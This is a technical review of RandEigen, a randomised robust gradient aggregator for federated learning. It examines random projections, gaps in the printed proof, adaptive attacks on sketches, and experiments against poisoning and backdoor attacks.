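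### Who was first

Strong aggregators with a running time of Õ(nd) existed before RandEigen, although Lee and colleagues present it as the first and write that, to the best of their knowledge, all earlier ones take time Ω(nd²). Dong and colleagues proved a running time of Õ(nd) with no hidden dependence on ε in 2019, and Depersin and Lecué independently reached near-linear time in the same month. If ε counts as a constant, as it does in Lee and colleagues' bias bounds, Cheng and colleagues were first, in 2018.

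The entropy filter is also iterative, so RandEigen is not the first iterative filter with this running time either. The older algorithms have a better order of bias, √ε·σ instead of Õ(1)·σ. The block-means algorithm of Depersin and Lecué, which also predates RandEigen, runs in near-linear time without a bound on the clean variance and needs only a limit on the number of corrupted vectors.

RandEigen has practical advantages over these predecessors. Its theorem covers corrupted fractions up to 1/12, compared with 1/300 for block means and about 1/540 for the printed proof of the entropy filter. The algorithm needs no semidefinite programming solver, and Lee and colleagues ran it in neural-network training against ten attacks. They may well have been the first to test a strong near-linear-time aggregator this way.

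## What a random projection preserves and what it loses

A random projection can shorten every gradient before filtering begins, as in RandEigen. The server multiplies each gradient once by a random matrix, which reduces it from d entries to perhaps a thousand, and runs every round of filtering on the short versions. As with the sketch for entropy scores, it still averages the full vectors at the end. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that the projection nearly preserves the distances between vectors, but a filter relies on the direction of greatest variance, which the projection can lose even when it preserves those distances.

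In this section, k is the number of dimensions after projection, not the multiple in the filter's threshold.

### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved in their 1984 lemma that a linear map can take n vectors of any dimension d to k dimensions, with k of order log(n)/η², and keep every pairwise distance within a factor of 1 ± η. A random map does this with high probability. The server fills a d × k matrix A with independent normal entries with mean 0 and variance 1/k, then replaces each vector x with xA.

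Each entry of xA is a random combination of all the entries of x, and its variance is ‖x‖²/k. The squared length of xA is the sum of k such squares. It therefore equals ‖x‖² on average and typically misses it by a fraction √(2/k), or 4 per cent for k = 1,250. The probability of missing by more than a fraction η is at most

2 · exp(−(η² − η³)k/4).

To cover all distances, the proof applies this bound to the n(n − 1)/2 differences between vectors and adds up the failure probabilities. This sum introduces the log n term in the projected dimension, which does not depend on the original length d.

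For 100 vectors and k = 1,250, the formula gives a probability above 99 per cent that the projection keeps all 4,950 squared distances within 25 per cent of their true values, and so the distances themselves within about 13 per cent. Keeping the squared distances within 10 per cent would require a k of about 6,100. Lee and colleagues use a k close to 1,250 for d = 2¹⁸.

Multiplying by A takes ndk operations. For 100 vectors with 2¹⁸ entries, that is 3.3 × 10¹⁰, about twelve times as many as computing the exact inner products. Storing A takes 1.3 GB at four bytes per entry. A dense projection needs fewer operations than the exact inner products only if n is larger than k.

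*Optimal approximate matrix product in terms of stable rank* (Cohen, Nelson and Woodruff, 2015) discusses two faster families of projections. The subsampled randomised Hadamard transform flips the signs of the entries at random, mixes them with a fast transform similar to the Fourier transform, and keeps k of the results. This takes on the order of nd·log d operations, or about 4.7 × 10⁸ in the same example. Sparse projections use a matrix of mostly zeros, so their running time depends on the number of non-zero gradient entries. In the paper's analysis, both families need a somewhat larger k than a Gaussian matrix does. A server can avoid this by applying a fast projection first and then a Gaussian one to the shortened result.

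*Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse projection matrix whose entries are +1, 0 or −1, multiplied by a constant. If a third of the entries are non-zero, the projection takes a third of the multiplications that a dense matrix would need.

### Background variance

Let v₁, …, v_d be the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix Σ and λ₁, …, λ_d the variances along them. After projection, the covariance matrix is

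AᵀΣA = λ₁a₁a₁ᵀ + … + λ_d a_d a_dᵀ, where aⱼ = Aᵀvⱼ.

Each aⱼ has a length of about 1, so every original direction keeps its own variance. But the original directions were perpendicular, and d vectors cannot all be perpendicular in k dimensions. Each aⱼ has some component along every other one, with an average square of about 1/k. The variance along a₁ is therefore about

λ₁ + (tr(Σ) − λ₁)/k,

where tr(Σ) is the total variance. The second term is a background that appears in every direction of the short vectors, including those in which nothing unusual has happened.

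The background is smaller than the largest variance if k exceeds the effective rank, which is the total variance divided by the largest variance, tr(Σ)/‖Σ‖₂. The effective rank is 1 if the vectors vary along a single line, and m if they vary equally in m directions. For n vectors, it can't exceed n − 1.

Cohen and colleagues prove a precise version of this condition. Let X be the centred data matrix, G = XXᵀ/n the matrix of inner products, and G′ the same matrix computed from the projected vectors. For any m ≥ 1, a random projection to k dimensions, with k of order (m + log(1/δ))/η², satisfies

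‖G′ − G‖₂ ≤ η · (‖Σ‖₂ + tr(Σ)/m)

with probability at least 1 − δ. If m is the effective rank, the right-hand side is 2η‖Σ‖₂, so a k of order (effective rank)/η² is enough to approximate the top variance. Cohen and colleagues call the ratio the stable rank and state the theorem for products of two matrices, of which G is a special case.

Earlier results either required k to grow with the full rank, even when most directions had almost no variance, or had a worse dependence on η or the size of the matrix. The new bound is optimal for projections chosen without looking at the data. The hardest case is a matrix with equal variance in all its directions, so its rank and effective rank are equal.

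An error of 2η‖Σ‖₂ is small enough for filtering. If u is the top eigenvector of G′, the variance of the full vectors along Xᵀu is at least (1 − 4η)‖Σ‖₂. With η = 0.05, the server finds a direction with at least 80 per cent of the top variance.

### A planted direction that disappears

Suppose a server averages 10,000 vectors with a million entries each. In 9,000 of them, the entries are independent and have variance 1. The other 1,000 are the same except that an attacker has shifted them all by 47 in one direction. This shifts the mean by 4.7 and adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 47², or about 200, to the variance along that direction.

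A standard result on random matrices shows that such a planted variance affects the top direction only when it exceeds the noise variance multiplied by √(dimensions/vectors). Before projection, this threshold is √(1,000,000/10,000) = 10, and the planted variance of 200 is far above it. The top variance rises from 121 to about 300, and the top direction lies within about 35 degrees of the attacker's.

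The server now projects the vectors to 1,250 dimensions. The total variance of a million spreads over 1,250 directions, giving a background of 800 in each, and the threshold becomes 800 × √(1,250/10,000), or 283. The planted variance is still about 200, now below the threshold, so it no longer affects the top direction. The top variance is about 1,470 with or without the attack, and its direction is unrelated to the corrupted vectors.

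The projection preserves distances well, typically changing them by 2 per cent, but distances are little use for finding this attack. Even before projection, two clean vectors lie about 1,414 apart, while a clean and a corrupted vector lie about 1,415 apart. The filter detects the attack because 1,000 small deviations point the same way, and after projection the background variance hides this pattern.

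Yang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *How to reduce dimension with PCA and random projections?*, calculate how much different projections weaken a planted signal. They reduce the number of samples instead of the length of the vectors, but the same formulas apply if you swap rows and columns. An orthogonal projection leaves the noise variance at 1 and multiplies the planted variance by k/d. When d/k is 800, a planted variance of 200 falls to 0.25, which gives the same signal-to-noise ratio as 200 to 800.

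Yang and colleagues find that orthogonal projections preserve the signal better than CountSketch, a very sparse projection, and that CountSketch usually preserves it better than a Gaussian matrix. These differences are negligible when the server shortens the vectors 800-fold. The extra factor in the formula for CountSketch is then 1 − exp(−800), which is almost exactly 1, so switching to another projection would not recover the planted direction.

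Even without projection, a real filter would not flag a planted variance of 200, because its threshold is several times the clean top variance. If the threshold is √20 times that variance, the filter accepts a shift of up to about 7 before projection. Projection makes the clean top variance about twelve times as large, which raises the limit to 25. Relative to the clean standard deviation σ, which is 11 here, the limit rises from 0.64σ to 2.3σ.

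A larger k would help, but it would have to be several times the effective rank of the clean vectors, which is 1,000,000/121, or about 8,300. A dense projection to that many dimensions takes more operations than computing the exact inner products of all 10,000 vectors. A fast structured projection avoids this extra computation, but every later round of filtering would still have to process longer vectors.

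If the variance is concentrated in a few directions, 1,250 dimensions can be more than enough. For instance, when the j-th largest variance is proportional to 1/j, the effective rank of 10,000 vectors is only about 10. Whether a short projection is safe therefore depends on the gradients, and an attacker can exploit an effective rank that is too high without knowing A.

### When there are few vectors

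With 100 vectors, the effective rank is at most 99, well below 1,250. The table compares the two batch sizes for vectors with a million independent entries of variance 1. Its figures are approximate and apply when 10 per cent of the vectors are corrupted and the filter stops at √20 times the clean top variance.

| | 100 vectors | 10,000 vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 98 | 8,300 |
| Clean top variance before projection | 10,200 | 121 |
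| Clean top variance after projection | 16,500 | 1,470 |
| Largest accepted shift before projection | 63 | 7 |
| Largest accepted shift after projection | 83 | 25 |

Projection raises the largest accepted shift by about a third for the small batch and more than triples it for the large one. The absolute shifts are larger for the small batch because its clean top variance is larger.

If n is well below k, the projection nearly preserves the length of every combination of the n vectors, and not only the distances between pairs. Such a projection is called a subspace embedding. Zuo and colleagues give an explicit condition for it:

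k ≥ (18/η²) · (n + 2·ln(2/δ)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the projection then keeps every squared length in the space spanned by the vectors within a factor of 1 ± η of its original value. For 100 vectors, η = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, this requires a k of about 8,000.

The condition is conservative. According to random-matrix theory, a Gaussian matrix changes squared lengths by a factor between about (1 − √(n/k))² and (1 + √(n/k))². With n = 100 vectors and k = 1,250, the variance along any direction changes by a factor between roughly 0.5 and 1.65. In the worst case, this loosens the filter's bias bound by a factor of about 1.8.

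A subspace embedding also covers any shorter list the filter might leave, because the remaining vectors and their mean lie in the same space. This matters because the server reuses the projection A in every round, so which vectors survive depends on A, and a guarantee for one fixed list doesn't automatically extend to them. With more vectors than dimensions, the projection cannot be a subspace embedding, so a proof has to handle this dependence another way.

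For 100 vectors, computing exact inner products takes less work than a dense projection, so the projection is most useful for large batches whose variance is concentrated in a few directions.

### Why the projection must stay secret

The guarantees above require the vectors to be independent of A. An attacker who knows A can choose a direction v with Aᵀv = 0, which the projection discards. When d is a million and k is 1,250, there are 998,750 perpendicular directions of this kind. The attacker takes a vector that looks honest and adds a billion times v. The new vector has the same short version as the original, so the filter treats the two alike. But the server averages the full vector, so the attacker can bias the average without limit by adding larger multiples of v.

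The attacker can use almost exactly the direction it wants. To oppose the honest update, it computes the opposite of that update and subtracts the component in the row space of A, which is the only part that affects the projection. For a direction chosen without regard to A, the result typically keeps 99.9 per cent of the original length.

Checking the lengths of the full vectors takes only nd operations and would stop the most extreme versions of this attack, but it would not restore a strong bound, because corrupted vectors of ordinary length can all point in the same direction.

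Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, describe the opposite error, in which a vector appears too long. Their example is a sketch that estimates a vector's squared length by multiplying each entry by a random sign, adding up the results and squaring the sum. If the attacker sends a vector whose d entries equal those signs, the estimate is d², but the true squared length is d.

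Woodruff and Zhou call an attacker who sees the sketch and its random numbers a white-box attacker, and one who sees only the outputs a black-box attacker. They report that, in general, no sketch much smaller than the vector can estimate lengths reliably against a white-box attacker. Cryptographic methods help if the attacker's computing power is limited, but they guarantee only that, for whole-number entries of size at most M, the estimate is accurate to within a factor of M·√(d/k). That factor is at least 28 for d = 1,000,000 and k = 1,250.

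### Learning the projection from the server's answers

If the server uses the same A in every training step, keeping it secret is not enough. Clients receive the updated model after each step and may be able to work out from it whether the server kept their vectors, which would reveal a little about A each time.

Hardt and Woodruff (2012), in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?*, proved that an attacker can exploit answers of this kind against any linear sketch, meaning any fixed matrix that shortens vectors. In their setting, the attacker submits vectors, and the defender sees only the sketches and must say whether each vector is short (length at most 1) or long (length at least B). The attack works in four steps:

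1. Submit many random Gaussian vectors and keep those that the defender calls long. On average, these have a slightly larger component in the directions that the matrix can see.
2. Compute the direction in which the kept vectors are largest overall. The small tendencies add up, so this direction lies almost entirely in the visible space.
3. Repeat the search at right angles to the directions already found.
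4. When nearly all the visible directions are known, submit vectors that avoid them.

The number of queries grows only polynomially with k and B. The result holds even if the defender has unlimited computing power and the sketch is almost as long as the original vector.

A defender can withstand more queries by hiding information about the sketch's random numbers. Using a fresh sketch for every query is safe, as *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs* (2022) notes, but the total size then grows in proportion to the number of queries. *Breaking the Quadratic Barrier* (2025) describes a method that needs fewer sketches. It combines the answers of several independent sketches, and about √t of them are enough for t queries. The method uses differential privacy, which limits how much each answer reveals about the random numbers. For a fixed accuracy, a sketch with k dimensions can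 answer roughly k² adaptive queries this way.

Cohen and Stemmer (2026) prove in *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* that no fixed linear sketch can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. Each query in their attack combines a signal with Gaussian noise. The attacker uses the answers to change the directions of the noise while keeping its total size about the same, until the signal and the noise look alike in the sketch. Eventually, close to half of the defender's answers in some round are wrong. The attack works even if the defender knows about it and changes its method of answering after every query. It requires vectors with more than 40 times as many entries as the sketch, and gradients easily meet this requirement.

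The number of queries is of order k + α²k²·log(2 + α²k²), where α is the relative accuracy the defender must achieve. For a constant α and k = 1,250, k² is about 1.6 million. Twenty malicious clients receive only 8,000 answers over 400 training steps, but 20 corrupted vectors per step would receive two million answers over 100,000 steps. If the defender needs an accuracy of about 1/√k, or 3 per cent, the number of queries falls to order k. These figures indicate only the scale of the danger, because the theorem omits constants and applies to estimates of length, whereas a filter assesses vectors jointly and its decisions are visible only indirectly.

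The server can avoid the problem by drawing a new projection at every training step, because the attacker then can't learn anything about the next projection from past answers. Zuo and colleagues suggest redrawing the matrix each round for this reason, and RandEigen draws a new one every time it runs. Hardt and Woodruff point out that this may be impossible in other applications, where the system stores only the sketch and can't go back to the original vector. A server that aggregates gradients has the full vectors, so it can draw A after they arrive. A new projection does not remove the background variance, though, so a direction hidden by a high effective rank is likely to stay hidden at every step.

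## RandEigen: the algorithm and its proof

RandEigen, by Lee and colleagues, runs a randomised filter on projected gradients. The server supplies only the received vectors and an upper limit ε on the corrupted fraction. RandEigen needs no bound on the clean variance because the filter stops when the largest variance stops changing, not when that variance falls below a threshold. Their proof aims to show that the bias is at most a multiple of σ that does not depend on d. However, the multiple is large, and several steps of the proof do not hold as printed.

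### The steps

In what follows, k is the number of dimensions after projection. The server first draws a d × k matrix A of independent normal entries with mean 0 and variance 1/k, where k = ln(d)/0.1². It multiplies every gradient by A once, which gives n short vectors, and then repeats these steps for at most 2εn rounds:

1. Compute the covariance matrix of the short vectors, and estimate its top direction and top variance by power iteration from a random start.
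2. Stop if the top variance differs from that of the previous round by a fraction of 10⁻⁵ or less.
3. Give each short vector a score equal to its distance from the mean along the top direction.
4. Stop if (1 − 5ε)n or fewer vectors remain.
5. Remove each vector with a probability equal to its score divided by the highest score, and discard the full-length gradient it came from.

The server returns the plain average of the full-length gradients that remain. The value of k is 1,248 for the image networks in the experiments, where d = 2¹⁸, and 1,871 for the language model BERT, which has about 2²⁷ parameters.

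Lee and colleagues set the tolerance of the power iteration to 0.1 and run ln(4k)/(2·|ln 0.9|) passes, which is about 40 for k = 1,248. After these passes, the bound they use guarantees only that the direction found has at least 45 per cent of the top variance. The calculation in their appendix reaches 90 per cent but takes twice as many passes. The lower guarantee has little effect on the scores, since a filter can work with any direction of unusually high variance, but it does affect the comparison in step 2.

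### What ends the loop

Lee and colleagues replace the ordinary filter's variance threshold with the convergence test in step 2, arguing that the top variance stops changing once the outliers are gone. The two rules are not equivalent, because a variance can stop changing while it is still large. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025), which uses RandEigen to aggregate clients' updates, nevertheless calls the new rule an "equivalent heuristic".

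With 100 vectors, the test will also rarely succeed when it should. Every round removes at least one vector, which typically changes the top variance by 1 per cent or more, about a thousand times the tolerance. Even on an unchanged list, two runs of power iteration from different random starts can give values that differ by more than 10⁻⁵ when several directions have similar variances.

In such cases the loop continues until the list reaches the floor of (1 − 5ε)n vectors or the loop reaches its limit on rounds. Lee and colleagues added the floor to protect clean vectors, but the server checks it only before each removal, so one removal can take the list far below it. Suppose all 100 vectors are clean and their positions along the top direction look Gaussian. The average score is then about 0.8 standard deviations and the highest is about 2.75. For ε = 0.01, the floor is 95, but one round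 cuts the list from 100 vectors to about 70.

Removing 30 of 100 clean vectors can shift their mean by up to √(30/70)·σ, or 0.65σ. The shift comes close to this maximum when the clean vectors vary about equally in many directions. The optimal error is of order √ε·σ, which is 0.1σ at ε = 0.01, so the shift can be several times larger than this even in a training step without an attack.

The example of 90 clean vectors and ten corrupted ones at distance 10 shows the same effect. The ordinary filter stops after the first round because the variance is about 1, which is below its threshold. RandEigen continues because the variance has fallen from 9.9 to about 1. If the scores stay roughly Gaussian, the list shrinks from 78 vectors to about 55, which is still above the floor of 50, and then to about 38.

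At ε = 0.2, the setting in most of the reported experiments, the floor is zero. The printed rule would allow up to 40 rounds, but a list that lost 30 per cent or more of its entries each round would run out after about ten. The released code presumably stops sooner.

### The theorem

Lee and colleagues first analyse a version that keeps their stopping rules but works on the full vectors with exact eigendecompositions. For ε up to 1/12, they claim an expected bias of at most β·σ, where σ² is again the largest variance of the clean vectors in any direction and

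β = √20 · (2/ε + 2).

The proof assumes that the clean set is (5ε, δ)-stable with δ = √20·σ. Every finite set meets this assumption, because it is stable with δ = √(5ε/(1 − 5ε))·σ, which is 0.85σ at ε = 1/12, well below √20·σ.

The bound gets worse as the attacker gets weaker. The table compares it with the optimal order, √ε, and shows how many dimensions are needed for β to be smaller than √(εd), the order of the bound for the trimmed mean and the median. The table omits the constants in √ε and √(εd).

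| Corrupted fraction ε | β | β with the smallest valid δ | √ε | β is below √(εd) when d exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 116 | 22 | 0.29 | 1.6 × 10⁵ |
| 0.05 | 188 | 24 | 0.22 | 7.1 × 10⁵ |
| 0.01 | 903 | 46 | 0.10 | 8.2 × 10⁷ |

The appendix gives the bias as order √ε in the sentence just before the theorem, but as order 1/ε in the theorem itself. Treating ε as a constant hides this difference.

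For a network with 2¹⁸ parameters and 5 per cent corruption, √(εd) is about 115, so the strong aggregator has the larger bound. With few clients, that bound is also looser than a simple limit on the honest gradients. A single honest vector can lie at most √n·σ from the honest mean, since its squared distance cannot exceed the sum that n vectors contribute to the variance. For 100 vectors, this limit is 10σ, and the theorem for ε = 0.05 would allow an average almost 19 times as far from the honest mean. The theorem improves on the limit only when n is above about 35,000.

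β is larger than necessary. The proof works for any valid δ, and replacing √20·σ with √(5ε/(1 − 5ε))·σ gives the figures in the third column. These still rise as ε falls, but only roughly in proportion to 1/√ε.

### Why the bound grows as corruption shrinks

The factor 1/ε arises because the scores are plain distances rather than squared distances. Distances above a mean always add up to the same total as distances below it, so if the corrupted vectors all lie on one side of the mean, they account for at most half of the total score, however far out they are. This is why a round in the 100-vector example removes about 12 clean vectors along with the ten outliers.

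Lee and colleagues want to show that each round removes at least as many outliers as inliers in expectation. With plain distances, if the outliers all lie on one side of the mean, the expected number of outliers removed can at most equal the expected number of inliers removed, and only if all the inliers lie on the other side. The proof ensures that they do by assuming that the mean has shifted further from the inliers' centre than any inlier lies from that centre.

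That distance has to be large because, even without an attack, a fraction ε of honest vectors can lie far out. The proof classes these vectors as outliers and allows the rest to lie up to δ(2/ε + 1) from the centre. Once the shift is smaller than this radius, the argument no longer shows that the filter makes progress. The final bound is this radius plus another δ for the clean vectors that the filter has removed. A sharper value of δ reduces the radius to order σ/√ε. An argument that requires every inlier to be on one side can't do better, because a fraction ε of honest vectors can lie about that far out.

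A more tolerant argument could. Let s be the distance between the clean mean and the mean of the list along the top direction. The average score of the clean vectors is at most √(σ² + s²), while the corrupted vectors have a total score of at least s for each clean vector on the list. The expected number of clean vectors removed is therefore at most

√(1 + σ²/s²)

times the number of corrupted ones. This ratio is 2 when s is 0.58σ. A proof that accepted the loss of two clean vectors for each corrupted one would keep working down to that shift, whatever the value of ε. It could give a bound of order σ along the top direction, without the factor 1/ε.

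Reaching √ε·σ requires squared scores, which the ordinary filter uses. RandEigen could use them too, since squaring n numbers per round takes little computation, but the missing threshold would still be a problem.

### What the proof assumes about the projection

To move from full vectors to projected ones, Lee and colleagues argue that the top direction of the projected vectors is, at least in expectation, the projection of the original top direction u. They take v = Aᵀu and show that, averaged over all choices of A, multiplying v by the covariance matrix of the projected vectors gives a scalar multiple of v.

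This is true but uninformative, because it would hold for any vector in place of u. The entries of A are equally likely to be positive or negative, so Aᵀu averages to zero. The other side of the equation contains three copies of A and averages to zero for the same reason. In a single run, the top direction of the short vectors can be unrelated to u, as in the earlier example of 10,000 vectors with a planted shift.

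The next step concerns the scores. In the appendix, Lee and colleagues conclude that projection changes a vector's removal probability by at most 1/9, except with a probability of

8/d^0.225.

They call this high probability, but the guarantee can fail for a single vector with probability up to 0.48 when d = 2¹⁸ and up to 0.12 when d = 2²⁷. Summed over 100 vectors, these bounds give a total below 1 only if d exceeds about 8 × 10¹² parameters. Increasing k to about 5,000 would fix this, since the same formula then keeps the combined failure probability for 100 vectors below 1 per cent.

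A larger k would not repair the derivation. *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov, 2026) states the general rule that, with high probability, projection changes the inner product of two vectors by at most a small fraction of the product of their lengths. The error in a vector's score therefore depends on its full length, not just on how far it lies along the top direction. Lee and colleagues lose this dependence by replacing the vector x with the entry-by-entry product of x and u, but the inner product of that new vector with u is not the position of x along u.

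The typical error is the length of x divided by √k. For 100 vectors, each with 2¹⁸ independent entries of variance 1, the length is about 512 and the error is about 14.5. The scores remain usable because this error is well below the clean standard deviation σ, which is about 52. For 10,000 vectors, each with a million such entries, the error is about 27, which is larger than σ, at only 11.

The main text's version of the result allows an error proportional to the sum of the absolute values of x's entries. With the suggested settings and d = 2¹⁸, the failure probability is below 1 per cent, but the permitted error is about 59 per cent of the length of x. For the 100 vectors just described, that error is nearly 6σ, which is too large to separate honest vectors from corrupted ones.

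Shestakov and colleagues use random projections in a setting where the rule is enough. Their server computes a trusted gradient on its own data and scores each client by the inner product with it. The server fixes this trusted direction before drawing the projection. Their convergence proof also doesn't require the projected scores to select the same clients as the exact scores. RandEigen has no trusted direction and has to find a direction in the projected data, so it also needs the projection to preserve the covariance structure.

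It does for small batches, because the projection is then a subspace embedding. Projecting 100 gradients to 1,248 dimensions is therefore sound, though not for the reason the paper gives. For large batches, a correct theorem would need a condition on the effective rank of the gradients.

### A small shift in one direction

The most serious gap is in the analysis without projection. Lee and colleagues argue that if the top variance is the same in two successive rounds, the mean can no longer be far off along the top direction, because otherwise the variance would have fallen in expectation. They conclude that the mean is close to the clean one in every direction, since the top direction has the greatest variance.

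That conclusion does not follow, because vectors placed symmetrically on both sides of the mean create a large variance without shifting it. A one-sided group in another direction can shift the mean a lot while creating less variance. The ordinary filter avoids this problem because its threshold limits the variance in all directions at once.

An attacker who controls eight of 100 vectors can exploit this against the version without projection. Suppose the honest vectors have mean 0 and do not vary along two perpendicular axes. Such axes always exist when d is well above n, and an attacker who sees the honest vectors can find them. The attacker places four decoys on the first axis, two at +a and two at −a, and places the other four corrupted vectors at +b on the second axis, with a = 0.9991·b.

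| | Variance along the decoys' axis | Variance along the other axis |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1, 100 vectors | 0.0399·b² | 0.0384·b² |
| Round 2, 96 vectors | 0 | 0.0399·b² |

In the first round, the decoys' axis is the top direction. All four decoys have the highest score, so the server removes them with certainty. Every other vector scores zero and stays. The one-sided group now makes up four of 96 vectors instead of four of 100, which raises the variance along its axis slightly. The attacker has chosen a so that this new top variance equals the old one. The convergence test therefore succeeds and the loop ends.

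The server returns an average that is off by 4b/96, or b/24. For b = 24,000σ, the bias is 1,000σ, but the theorem bounds it by 121σ at ε = 0.08. The attacker can make b arbitrarily large. The example is deterministic, so the expected bias is equally large, and the theorem for the version without projection is false as stated.

The complete algorithm is harder to fool because the attacker doesn't know A. The projection stretches or shrinks the variance along each of the two axes by an independent random amount of about 4 per cent. The loop ends early only if the two variances are within 10⁻⁵ of each other after this distortion, which has a probability of about one in 7,000 per training step for k = 1,248. The projected axes are also no longer exactly perpendicular, so when their variances are this close, the top direction becomes a mixture of both, and the server is likely to remove some of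 the one-sided group together with the decoys.

The example therefore exposes a gap in the proof of RandEigen but is not a working attack on the algorithm. The printed proof starts from the theorem for the simpler version, which a proof for the complete algorithm can't do. Such a proof would have to use the randomness of the projection to show that accidental matches are rare, and it would also have to bound the damage when one occurs, since a single step with unbounded bias can ruin a model.

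Two further steps in the proof need repair. One is the argument that the top variance falls from round to round, which reaches a contradiction only up to a factor of 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of vectors. Lee and colleagues call the difference negligible for large n, but 1/n is smaller than the tolerance of 10⁻⁵ only if there are more than 100,000 vectors.

The second problem is the definition of an inlier, which requires a vector to be close to the centre in every direction at once. The supporting lemma shows only that, in any one direction, at most a fraction ε of the honest vectors lie far from the centre. With 100,000 honest vectors of a million independent entries each and ε = 0.05, σ is about 4.2 and the permitted radius is about 760. Each honest vector lies about 1,000 from the mean, so all of them would count as outliers. The problem does not affect batches of a few hundred vectors,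 because the permitted radius is then larger than any honest vector's distance from the mean.

### Counting the operations

Lee and colleagues give a running time of Õ(nd), which comes from the projection. They count the work inside each round as a power of log d, with no dependence on n. But computing the covariance matrix of n vectors of length k takes nk² multiplications, and there can be up to 2εn rounds, so the loop can add a term of order εn²k².

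The running time stays near-linear despite this term as long as εn is not much larger than d, which is almost always true in gradient averaging. The term can still dominate in practice. For d = 2¹⁸ and ε = 0.05, the loop's worst case takes longer than the projection once there are more than about 2,100 vectors. An attacker can force many rounds by spreading the corrupted vectors over perpendicular directions, at distances that grow tenfold from one direction to the next. The server could raise this threshold to about 33,000 vectors by applying power iteration to the short vectors directly, without building their covariance matrix.

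The table gives the counts for 100 vectors with 2¹⁸ entries and ε = 0.1.

| Step | Operations | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Projection, once | ndk | 3.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| Covariance matrix of the short vectors, per round | nk² | 1.6 × 10⁸ |
| Power iteration, per round | 40k² | 6.2 × 10⁷ |
| Loop, at most 20 rounds | 2εn·(nk² + 40k²) | 4.4 × 10⁹ |
| Exact inner products of the full vectors, once | n²d | 2.6 × 10⁹ |

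The projection takes k/n times as many operations as computing the exact inner products, and even the loop can take more operations than computing them. For the batch from the 20 clients with which Lee and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, the projection needs about 94 times as many multiplications as the exact method. For 10,000 vectors of 2¹⁸ entries, it needs about an eighth as many.

The matrix A also becomes unwieldy for large models. With 2²⁷ rows and 1,871 columns, it fills about a terabyte at four bytes per entry, so the server has to generate and apply it in pieces. Shestakov and colleagues consider dense random matrices impractical for modern models. For a layer whose parameters form a matrix, they propose multiplying that matrix by a small random matrix on each side. They used this method to halve the length of the parameter vector of ResNet-18, an image-recognition network. Compression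 and decompression took 6.5 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with 55 for a layer-by-layer Hadamard transform. Their length guarantee for this projection covers one fixed vector at a time, so using it in RandEigen would require a separate argument about the top direction.

With 100 clients, a server can skip the projection. It can compute the inner products between the clients' vectors once and run CAF on the resulting 100 × 100 matrix. CAF is a filter by Allouah and colleagues that, like RandEigen, needs no variance bound. With at most five corrupted vectors, CAF's proven bias bound is 0.59σ, compared with 188σ in RandEigen's theorem, and the whole computation takes less than a tenth of the operations RandEigen needs.

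## RandEigen in experiments

Because the proof of RandEigen has gaps, the evidence for using it is mostly experimental. Lee and colleagues trained small image classifiers and a language model while malicious clients attacked, and RandEigen withstood every attack they reported with up to a fifth of the clients corrupted. But none of those attacks targeted RandEigen's own rules, and it is unclear from the language model's timings how much of the model the server aggregated.

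### The set-up

In the main tests, 100 clients trained convolutional networks with about 2¹⁸ parameters on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST for 100 steps. In the text tests, 20 clients fine-tuned BERT for 20 steps on SST2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Lee and colleagues kept the text tests small because they had limited computing power. They compared RandEigen with the plain mean and with the block-wise filtering and no-regret methods of Zhu and colleagues, using blocks of 1,000 entries.

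Lee and colleagues tested the image networks against two backdoor attacks, one targeted attack, the older attack on the trimmed mean, and HIDRA. They tested BERT against HIDRA and embedding poisoning, a backdoor attack on language models. Three further attacks, described below, bring the number of distinct attacks to nine. The paper reports ten, apparently because it counts HIDRA separately for images and text.

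### Results with a fifth of the clients corrupted

The first table gives the final accuracy, in per cent, without an attack and under the two untargeted attacks. The image results are averages of five runs.

| Attack | Dataset | RandEigen | Block-wise filtering | Block-wise no-regret | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | MNIST | 94.5 | 93.0 | 93.5 | 94.5 |
| None | Fashion-MNIST | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.0 | 81.1 |
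| None | SST2 | 92.5 | 92.9 | 93.7 | 94.5 |
| HIDRA | MNIST | 93.4 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| HIDRA | Fashion-MNIST | 76.8 | 10.1 | 10.5 | 8.8 |
| HIDRA | SST2 | 92.7 | 43.7 | 47.1 | 44.8 |
| Trimmed-mean attack | MNIST | 94.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 | 14.7 |
| Trimmed-mean attack | Fashion-MNIST | 77.8 | 78.0 | 78.4 | 12.3 |

Under HIDRA, the block-wise methods did about as badly as no defence, as one would expect if they removed nothing. Their accuracy was close to random guessing on the image datasets and slightly below it on SST2, which has only two classes. RandEigen's accuracy was about one percentage point lower on MNIST and four points lower on Fashion-MNIST than in training without an attack.

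The second table gives the attack success rate, the percentage of test inputs with the trigger or target feature that the model misclassified as the attacker intended.

| Attack | Dataset | RandEigen | Block-wise filtering | Block-wise no-regret | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model replacement (backdoor) | MNIST | 5.4 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Model replacement (backdoor) | Fashion-MNIST | 10.0 | 10.4 | 10.1 | 31.1 |
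| Distributed backdoor | MNIST | 3.1 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 29.7 |
| Distributed backdoor | Fashion-MNIST | 14.0 | 14.1 | 13.4 | 34.7 |
| Model poisoning (targeted) | MNIST | 10.0 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 100 |
| Model poisoning (targeted) | Fashion-MNIST | 10.0 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 100 |
| Embedding poisoning (backdoor) | SST2 | 6.6 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 100 |

RandEigen and the block-wise no-regret method perform almost the same against these older attacks. The two image backdoors also succeeded only 20 to 35 per cent of the time without any defence.

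Small differences in either table probably mean little. Block-wise filtering reached 95.0 per cent accuracy on MNIST under the distributed backdoor attack, two percentage points more than without an attack, although an attack should not improve a defended model. The tables don't show how much the five runs varied.

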